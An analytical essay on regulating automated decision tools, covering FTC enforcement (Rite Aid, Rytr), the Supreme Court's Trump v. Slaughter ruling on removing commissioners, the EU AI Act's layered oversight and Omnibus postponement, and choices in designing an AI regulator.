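Suppose a tenant-screening tool confuses people with similar names, and five in every 1,000 applicants lose a flat as a result. The injury is substantial, and applicants can't avoid it if they don't know about the tool. If a cheap check would have caught the errors, the money saved by skipping it hardly outweighs the harm.

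Neither test sets a threshold for human involvement. If a vendor falsely tells an employer that its hiring tool is free of bias, the claim is deceptive whether the recruiter reads 50 of 1,000 files or all of them. Rejected applicants are less clearly protected than the employer, because the unfairness test requires injury to "consumers", and a job applicant isn't obviously buying anything from the employer.

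### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the company built a database of tens of thousands of people, often from blurry security camera pictures. When the software matched a customer's face to someone in the database, it alerted the staff, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police. Many of the matches were wrong. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single person in the database, from more than 130 shops between New York and Seattle. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

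The FTC argued that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, keeping poor pictures out of the database and training its staff properly. False matches were also more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Employees decided how to respond to each alert and carried out the searches and accusations themselves, so a law on "solely" automated decisions might not have applied. Their involvement was no defence under section 5.

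Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. To use such a system afterwards, it would have to test for errors and bias, tell people when it added them to a database, and stop if it could not control the risks. It also had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same.

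The FTC orders firms to delete models because deleting only the data would let them keep most of what they gained from it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit the data, and those numbers remain after the data is gone. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app company, Everalbum, delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. If a firm trains a model on ten million photos, one million of which it obtained improperly, it usually can't remove the effect of those million from the model, so it has to train a new one on the other nine million. That can cost more than a fine, and the FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first violation of section 5. Deletion was probably a milder penalty for Rite Aid, which had bought its software from others.

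### New commissioners and the same statute

The FTC Act provides for five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts how President Trump changed the membership. When he took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans, chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

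The dismissals mattered more for removing the opposition than for giving Republicans a majority. Republicans would soon have had one anyway, because Trump could fill Khan's seat with the Senate's approval. Commissioners in the minority can't block a decision, but they can publish a dissent that alerts Congress and gives a later majority arguments to use.

Ferguson had done this himself in the case of Rytr, an AI writing assistant. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes it as one of five cases the FTC announced together in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". Rytr had a feature that wrote reviews and testimonials, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC argued that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and the final order banned Rytr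 from offering any such service. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner dissented. He objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it.

In December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador set the order aside. By then they were the only commissioners, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports. In their decision, FTC (2025), they cited the president's AI Action Plan, which required the commission to review past orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". They also found that the original complaint had not supported a violation of the FTC Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

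Their legal argument was reasonable, because a tool that drafts reviews injures nobody until a user posts a false one. The 2024 majority could answer that few people need tens of thousands of honest reviews. Section 5 is vague enough to allow either view, so the reversal is poor evidence that policy moved away from what Congress agreed. It does show how coalitional drift, in which later politicians steer a regulator their way, can work. Ferguson already held his view in 2024, Trump put him in charge, and the plan then gave him a reason to reopen old cases. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

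### A change of direction

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers an AI system's outputs towards ideological or other goals. Earlier FTC work on AI had mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* points out. The new theory extends to how companies design their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls the theory "fairly aggressive", even though it came from an administration that wants less AI regulation.

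Suppose a vendor adjusts a hiring tool's scores so that men and women reach the top 50 at similar rates. In 2023, the FTC might have asked whether the vendor had checked for a gap between men and women. Under the 2026 proposal, it might ask whether the vendor had told employers about the adjustment. A vendor that tests its tool, adjusts it and openly says so could probably satisfy the FTC under either approach.

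The proposal also claims that section 5 can override state laws. The announcement, FTC (2026), says Colorado's AI act appears to "coerce" companies into altering outputs to suit the state's ideology. Colorado's governor had already signed the act's repeal.

Critics from different camps reject the claim about state laws. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, argued before the proposal appeared that section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. In a joint comment, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, says the commission cannot displace state laws when Congress has not done so. It also argues that letting the FTC decide which outputs are accurate enough would violate freedom of speech, and that requiring disclaimers would make the violation worse.

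The FTC's position on state AI laws is better evidence of drift than the Rytr case. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later Trump ordered the FTC to explain when section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The two commissioners issued that explanation nearly four months after his deadline. Ferguson said that the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. But a policy statement can't override a state law by itself, and a court might well reject the theory that section 5 does.

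In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about AI chatbots that people treat as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement and handle personal data. All three commissioners then in office approved the orders. The orders contain no accusation of lawbreaking, but they are evidence that the commission wanted to do more than leave AI companies alone.

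### Trump v. Slaughter

Slaughter sued to get her job back, and the lower courts sided with her because of a 1935 precedent about the same statute. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who had called the FTC a "bureaucracy gone insane". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court and held no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal. Congress later created many more commissions with similar protection.

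On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president can't carry out the laws alone, and Roberts reasoned that a president can take responsibility for subordinates only if free to dismiss them. He argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first government departments, and that the Court confirmed it in a 1926 case about a postmaster. In his view, the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges firms in its own proceedings and sues them for penalties.

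Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention a power of dismissal. Congress and presidents had set up protected commissions since 1887, and she thought the two branches should decide how to weigh accountability against stability and impartiality. Roberts concluded from the 1789 debates that the power to dismiss comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot limit it. Sotomayor answered that members of Congress had debated only whether the president had such a power, not whether a statute could set conditions on it. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) sides with the dissenters and argues that Roberts cherry-picked evidence.

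The ruling concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning covers any agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. That would include almost any federal regulator of automated decisions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had also dismissed Democrats from agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

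The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices, again led by Roberts, let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that she should have had notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, but did not decide whether the charges justified dismissal. They also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, because the founding generation had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of presidential control.

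Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* observes that Roberts confirmed the Federal Reserve's exception "without very extensive reasoning". The Federal Reserve can also seek civil penalties, which looks like executive power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts against Slaughter, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The exception makes good sense as a credible commitment to stable money, but that reasoning could support other independent agencies too. The Court relied instead on history, which offers no precedent from 1791 for regulating algorithms.

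### Accountable to whom?

Roberts's main argument for presidential control is that it lets voters know whom to blame. The Rytr reversal gives this argument some support, because the commissioners openly cited the president's plan. Roberts also denied that independent agencies had ever been above politics. He quoted an article that Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, wrote before she became a justice, in which she argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more control over it. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

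But software regulation rarely decides presidential elections, or elections for Colorado's attorney general. Voters also need someone to tell them what an agency has done wrong, and when a commission votes 2–0, there is no dissenting commissioner to do so.

Opponents of the ruling also say it breaks a bargain. Sotomayor quoted the political scientist Robert Cushman, who found that nobody had proposed setting up the FTC without independence. In her view, the Court let Congress rely on its word for 90 years and then performed a "bait and switch". Roberts answered that Congress can't acquire a power that belongs to the president just by using it for a long time. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but shared some of Sotomayor's worry. He doubted that Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known presidents would control that power, and he wants courts to enforce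 stricter limits on delegation.

Roberts is concerned with accountability to today's voters, while the bargain argument concerns faithfulness to the Congress that passed the law. Presidential control can make an agency more responsive to current voters and therefore more likely to drift.

The FTC used to be only partly independent of the president. Sotomayor accepts that its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The three commissioners who approved the Rite Aid case were all Democrats, because both Republican seats were vacant. However, a president can now also dismiss commissioners of his own party who refuse an instruction. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations.

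### Will Congress delegate again?

Under the ally principle, legislatures should delegate to those who share their aims. Since *Slaughter*, a federal commission's aims are likely to follow the president's, so Congress has to guess which presidents will hold office while the statute is in force.

In the spatial model, the legislature wanted an outcome of 0 and lost 9 if it wrote a fixed rule. Suppose the current president also wants 0, the opposition's candidate wants 5, and an independent commission would want 2 whoever won the election.

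| Who sets the policy | Loss this term | Loss next term if the president's party wins | Loss next term if the opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, fixed rule | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent commission | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Commission under presidential control | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| The same, with policy limited to between −3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

Over two terms, the legislature loses 8 with an independent commission and 18 with a fixed rule. Without limits on policy, independence is the best choice if the opposition's chance of winning is above 32%, but *Slaughter* rules out independence. At 50%, the legislature would still delegate, but its expected loss would be 12.5 instead of 8. Above 72%, it would write the rule itself, as it would if the current president were the one who wanted 5.

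Limits on policy make delegation worthwhile again. In this example, they halve the loss from a hostile successor, so delegating beats the fixed rule however likely the opposition is to win. The model therefore predicts that legislatures will narrow their delegations more than they will reduce their number. Congress might define the human-involvement threshold in the statute instead of leaving it to a commission.

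Congress would find it hard to undo a mistaken delegation. Gorsuch describes a "ratchet effect", in which Congress can give power away by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back over a president's veto. Legislators who foresee this have another reason to be careful about delegating.

Legislators may delegate less carefully than the model suggests. Congress has long given broad powers to agencies, such as the FDA, whose heads a president can dismiss, and studies of the ally principle have had mixed results. Legislators who delegate to avoid blame may even welcome presidential control, since voters will then blame the president.

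Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority for decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. A president could still dismiss the other members, but then the commission could not act. That would stop a president from using the commission's powers aggressively, but a president who wanted less regulation might welcome the inaction.

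## The EU AI Act and its several layers of regulators

The European Union has spread the oversight of AI across many bodies, from its executive down to private committees that write technical standards. Several of these bodies were late with their work, and in July 2026 EU legislators postponed the AI Act's main duties by 16 months, days before they were due to start.

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from national governments, both had to agree on it. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including policing, education and employment.

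### Who received which power

The Act gives the most power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can change parts of the Act through *delegated acts*, settle details through *implementing acts*, and publish guidelines on how it interprets the Act. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and some of the systems built on them. Member states appoint *market surveillance authorities* to supervise most other systems.

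| Body | What it does under the Act | Who can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, by delegated act | Changes the list of high-risk uses, the conditions for exemption or the type of assessment | Parliament or Council, each acting alone |
| Commission, by implementing act | Settles details, such as technical specifications where standards are missing | A committee of national officials |
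| Commission, by guidelines | Explains its reading of the Act | Courts, which need not follow it |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems | EU Court of Justice |
| National market surveillance authorities | Supervise most other systems | National courts |
| CEN and CENELEC, private standards organisations | Write technical standards | Commission, which can decline to recognise a standard |
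| Notified bodies, often private testing firms | Assess some systems before sale | The national authorities that designate them |

Nobody outside the Commission votes on its guidelines, and the amending law of July 2026 gives these guidelines a slightly larger role. The original Act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting a template for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission will instead issue guidance with a voluntary template, which national officials will advise on but not vote on.

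### How legislators can veto a delegated act

The EU treaties let legislators give the Commission power to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission may add a use to Annex III, for example, but only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It may also change the conditions for exempting a system, as long as the change doesn't lower the Act's overall level of protection.

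A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but acts already in force stay in force. Most of these powers run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Each chamber's power to object to a delegated act is a stronger control than the threat of a new statute. In the earlier example with several veto players, an agency could move coverage from 6 to 4 because the chamber that wanted 4 would block any correction. If the Commission tried the same move by delegated act, the chamber that wanted 6 could object alone, and coverage would stay at 6.

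Parliament can veto a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. If 600 members vote and 340 of them object, the act still takes effect. Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act, so they must sometimes choose between a flawed change and none. The Commission can also often avoid a veto by expressing its view in guidelines instead.

### The Meroni doctrine

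EU law also limits how much discretion the legislators or the Commission can give to other bodies. The doctrine comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices through levies on steelmakers. An Italian steel company contested its levy and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion, because the real choices would then pass to a body that the treaties had not made responsible for them.

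The Court softened the doctrine in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain bets on falling share prices in emergencies. The regulator had some discretion, but legislators had set detailed conditions and courts could review its decisions. In terms of the spatial model, EU agencies can have only a narrow range of discretion, even when a wide one would serve the legislature better.

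The *Meroni* doctrine is probably one reason the AI Office belongs to the Commission, although a new agency would also have cost money and taken time. In 2023 Parliament proposed an independent office with its own legal personality. *Meroni* would have restricted what such an office could decide, whereas an office within the Commission can use the Commission's own powers. The drawback is that its officials answer to politicians who also want to promote Europe's AI industry, so the AI Office is much less of a trustee than the data protection authorities.

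The Omnibus treats private assessors the same way. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw it immediately.

Technical standards are harder to reconcile with the doctrine. CEN and CENELEC formally exercise no discretion over anyone, because companies may ignore their standards and the Commission decides whether to recognise them. But most companies will probably follow a recognised standard rather than work out for themselves what a phrase like "appropriate" accuracy requires, which leaves much of the discretion with the people who write the standards.

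### A hiring tool passes through the layers

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that scores job applicants. The Act calls the company the *provider* and the employer that uses the tool the *deployer*.

The provider initially decides whether the tool is high-risk. If it is, the provider must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Because the Act states these requirements in general terms, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards. A standard becomes a *harmonised standard* when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding requirement.

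The provider also assesses its own finished tool. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the company that makes a hiring tool declares that the tool conforms to the Act, attaches the CE mark (also used on toys and kettles) and registers the tool in an EU database. The tool can therefore reach employers with an official-looking mark before anyone outside the company has examined it. The Commission could use a delegated act to require outside assessment of hiring tools.

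An employer that uses the tool must tell applicants about it and assign competent people to oversee it. A national authority can demand the provider's documents, order corrections and impose fines.

The provider's regulator depends on who built the underlying model. If the provider used another firm's model, a national authority supervises the provider. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would still supervise the employers using the tool. The AI Office would also be in charge if a very large online platform, such as LinkedIn, built the tool into its service.

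According to Data Protection Report, an employer can become a provider without writing any software, by using a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose or setting up an agent to sift CVs. The employer then takes on a developer's duties, including the technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's maker must help by sharing information and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives chatbot makers a reason to include such a prohibition in their terms of use.

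### Article 6(3) and the 1,000 applicants

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
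- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies.

The words "materially influencing" resemble Colorado's test, but the European Commission applies them very differently. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is high-risk. It also treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider can't gain the exemption by arguing separately that its tool has little influence. This approach has a practical advantage because a provider must classify its tool before selling it, when it can't know whether a recruiter will read 50 files or all 1,000.

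The earlier example was a tool that scores 1,000 applicants for a recruiter who reads the top 50 files. Scoring involves a value judgement, so the Commission does not regard it as a narrow procedural task. The tool scores applicants before the recruiter has done any work that it could improve, and it goes beyond preparation because it evaluates each applicant. It almost certainly profiles the applicants too, which alone would rule out the exemption.

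The tool is therefore high-risk for all 1,000 people, including the 50 whose files the recruiter reads. In a very similar example from the Commission, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters may override it. The tool would still be high-risk if the recruiter read every file, whereas in California genuine review of every file would take it outside the rules.

| What the tool does with the 1,000 applications | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
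|---|---|
| Converts CVs to one file format | Exempt |
| Sorts degrees into standard categories without judging them | Exempt |
| Scores applicants; recruiter reads the top 50 files | High-risk |
| Scores applicants; recruiter reads every file | High-risk |
| Compares the recruiter's finished decisions with past ones | Possibly exempt |
| Does the same and also evaluates the recruiter | High-risk, because it profiles the recruiter |

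A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the tool into parts. If one component sorts applicants' degrees and feeds the result to another that scores the applicants, the Commission treats the two as a single system.

The Commission had little choice on hiring scores, because the legislators themselves excluded profiling from the exemption. Critics could blame the Commission for making "materially influencing" almost irrelevant, since a recruiter who ignores a score has not been influenced by it. The Commission has more discretion over tools that don't evaluate people. For example, it would exempt software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications, but not software that chooses the qualifications. This distinction seems sensible, because a needless degree requirement can exclude people before anyone scores them.

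The guidelines are not binding and may still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

Broad coverage also gives each applicant limited protection, because most of the duties concern how companies build and oversee the tool. Whether a rejected applicant can insist on a human decision still depends mainly on the GDPR and the EU court's ruling on credit scores.

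Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system and show its assessment to an authority on request. An authority can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept the duty to register but removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. Journalists and campaign groups will be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies.

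### Late standards, late guidelines and missing authorities

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so they began work on requirements that could still change. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they missed the first deadline, in April 2025. In June the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, did not come out until October 2026, when the others were still in development.

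The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems, and released only a draft, on 19 May. A senior official had said in January that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty and would take longer, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

Member states were due to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but some struggled to appoint anybody. In October 2026 Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant, told a conference in Baku that member states were still setting up market surveillance authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). A designated authority also needs staff who can read a provider's technical file, and the Act leaves each government to pay for them.

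A missing authority does more damage than a missing standard. A provider without a standard can still try to comply with the Act directly, at greater cost and with less certainty. But if a state has no authority, nobody there can check a hiring tool's documents or act on a complaint about it. Companies could also find the Act easier to ignore there than in neighbouring states, even though the same text applies.

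### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

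For some tools, the postponement may last indefinitely. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model, but tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2026 would have been covered under the old date. Under the new one, its provider can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the duties as long as the design stays essentially the same. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may eventually lose the exemption, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

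The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. The original Act let the Office supervise AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. The Office now has exclusive authority over these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also gained exclusive authority over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, courts and AI that police forces provide.

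The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

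Legislators were less precise about money. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Office can recover the costs of a case from a company that broke the rules, but it first needs the staff to bring the case.

### Did the delay force the legislators' hand?

The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late standards and late national authorities, and the timeline supports this. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines before the Commission proposed any change, and by August 2026 there was still no harmonised standard for high-risk systems. Without the Omnibus, companies would have had to comply without the help the Act had led them to expect, and some would have had no national authority to ask.

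Legislators also made some choices they probably would have avoided if they had only wanted an excuse to weaken the law. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, with final dates as a backstop. That would have let the Commission itself decide when companies had enough help. Parliament wanted fixed dates instead (AI Law Wiki, *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, 2026), and the final law has them. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce fake intimate images of people without their consent.

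However, industry wanted a postponement regardless of whether the standards were ready. More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They got 16 months for systems such as hiring tools. The Omnibus also relaxed duties that did not depend on standards. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Legislators justified this change by citing the burden on companies.

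Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when the standards organisations miss a deadline. The Omnibus lists these "common specifications" among the things that were late too. Writing them might have taken as long as finishing the standards, but their absence shows that the standards organisations, the lowest layer, were not solely to blame. The Commission requested the standards, controlled the fallback and missed its own deadline for guidelines. It then proposed the remedy, since it is the only body that can propose EU laws.

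The delays probably made some postponement unavoidable by the spring of 2026. IAPP considers the Commission's lateness a major reason the Omnibus moved so quickly. But delay does not explain the looser training duty or the missing reasons in the database. Both fit better with an existing wish among companies and the Commission to lighten the law. Internal Commission evidence, such as drafts of the Omnibus from before the August 2025 deadline, would help show which motive came first.

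The fixed dates could recreate the same problem. The duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready. In that case, companies will have a precedent to cite when they ask for more time.

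## How to design a regulator of automated decisions

EU legislators spread AI oversight among many bodies, several of which finished their work late. New York City's Council relied on a single department, which checked 32 companies in two years. A legislature designing a new regulator can avoid some of these failures, but a safeguard against one kind of drift often makes another more likely.

### One regulator or many

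In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a single US agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. It would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, set performance standards, and require the most dangerous algorithms to be approved before sale. One of Tutt's sample standards would require 95% confidence that the applicants a hiring tool favours do not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. New York City makes employers publish a similar figure but does not set a limit for it.

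Tutt's main argument for a single agency is that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. Two agencies could then regulate it differently, and neither would learn from the other. Tutt also borrows an argument that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren made for a US consumer finance agency. They argued that bank regulators had little motivation to use their authority to protect borrowers, and that the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked the authority. An agency that only oversees algorithms is less likely to treat that work as a sideline, as New York's consumer department seems to have done.

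Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their September 2026 bill, which Reason describes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, has not become law.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, advise against creating a "superregulator" for AI. At least eight US federal agencies already oversee AI in fields such as medical devices, self-driving cars and employment. A new agency would have to absorb their powers or coordinate with them, would know less about each field than they do, and might hire away their few experts. Guha and colleagues also find the record of similar reorganisations uninspiring.

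A single agency also gives industry and later politicians just one target. *Regulatory System Design*, a study of delegation based on the work of the economist Jerry Ellig, lists "monopoly provision" among the main problems, and a legislature with only one regulator has no other to compare it with. Tutt accepts that two agencies are harder to capture than one, and would let existing agencies keep some of their authority. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that the FDA model could lead to "check-box certification" and draw attention away from powers that agencies already have.

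The FDA and California's privacy agency are both specialised regulators, yet both changed their policies substantially. Specialisation seems to improve a regulator's knowledge more than the stability of its policies. For hiring tools, an existing employment regulator with a well-funded technical unit is probably a better choice than a specialised one, because many of the hard questions are about employment. Without money for that unit, the regulator would lack the technical expertise it needs, as happened in New York.

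### A threshold in the statute or in the rules

If the statute defines how much a tool must shape a decision before people have rights, neither the regulator's staff nor a new head can easily change who has those rights. But the definition will become outdated as software changes, which causes policy drift. If the regulator sets the threshold in its rules instead, it can update the threshold more easily as software changes, but its staff or a new head can also more easily change who has rights.

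The best evidence for writing detailed rules into the law comes from the EU, where legislators ruled out exemptions for profiling and so left the European Commission almost no room to exempt hiring scores. In California, where voters left "automated decisionmaking technology" undefined, the agency went through three thresholds in under two years. But detail helps only if the wording is clear. The FDA interpreted four fairly detailed conditions in four different ways.

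To write a detailed statute, legislators must also settle conflicts that they could leave unresolved in a vague one. For example, an employer needs data on applicants' race and sex to measure bias, but privacy law generally requires it to collect as little data as possible. When a president ordered US agencies to assess racial disparities in their own programmes, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered them. Guha and colleagues point out that by enacting only broad principles, Congress leaves such conflicts to companies and officials. But if Congress tries to settle them itself, it may fail to agree and pass nothing, as has happened with comprehensive privacy law.

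Legislators can also set a minimum that the regulator can add to but not reduce. The EU's limit on changes to its exemptions works a little like this. A minimum suits a legislature that fears a weak regulator more than an overzealous one. A legislature with the opposite fear could set a maximum instead.

### Who has the last word on meaning

From 1984 to 2024, when a firm and a regulator disagreed about an ambiguous word in a statute, such as "substantially", US federal courts generally accepted the regulator's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read it differently. This was called *Chevron* deference, after the case that established it. While the Supreme Court was considering that case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

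In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they must decide for themselves what the statute means.

*Loper Bright* makes one kind of coalitional drift harder. Suppose a federal statute covered decisions that software "substantially" makes, and a recruiter read 50 of 1,000 files. Under *Chevron*, one administration could have counted the 950 unread applicants as covered and the next could have excluded them, and a court might have had to accept both readings. Now the first court ruling, which may reflect the judges' own preferences, largely settles the matter. That ruling also applies to tools that nobody has invented yet, which makes policy drift harder for an agency to correct.

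Congress can still give an agency the final say, or close to it, on what a term means by expressly authorising the agency to define it. A court then mainly checks whether the agency stayed within that authority. Congress would be wise to grant the authority clearly because, as Caputo explains, the Supreme Court also requires very explicit authority for agency decisions on "major questions". *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state law, so it does not determine how much weight Colorado's judges should give their attorney general's reading of "materially influence".

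The EU's top court has never had a rule like *Chevron*, and its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*) shows what judges can do when they have the final say on what a law means. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information, so she complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which declined to act. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision, which is a reasonable argument if "solely automated" is read literally.

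The court instead reasoned that, if SCHUFA were right, the lender would owe people like her an explanation it could not give, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA, which did know, would owe them nothing under that provision. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

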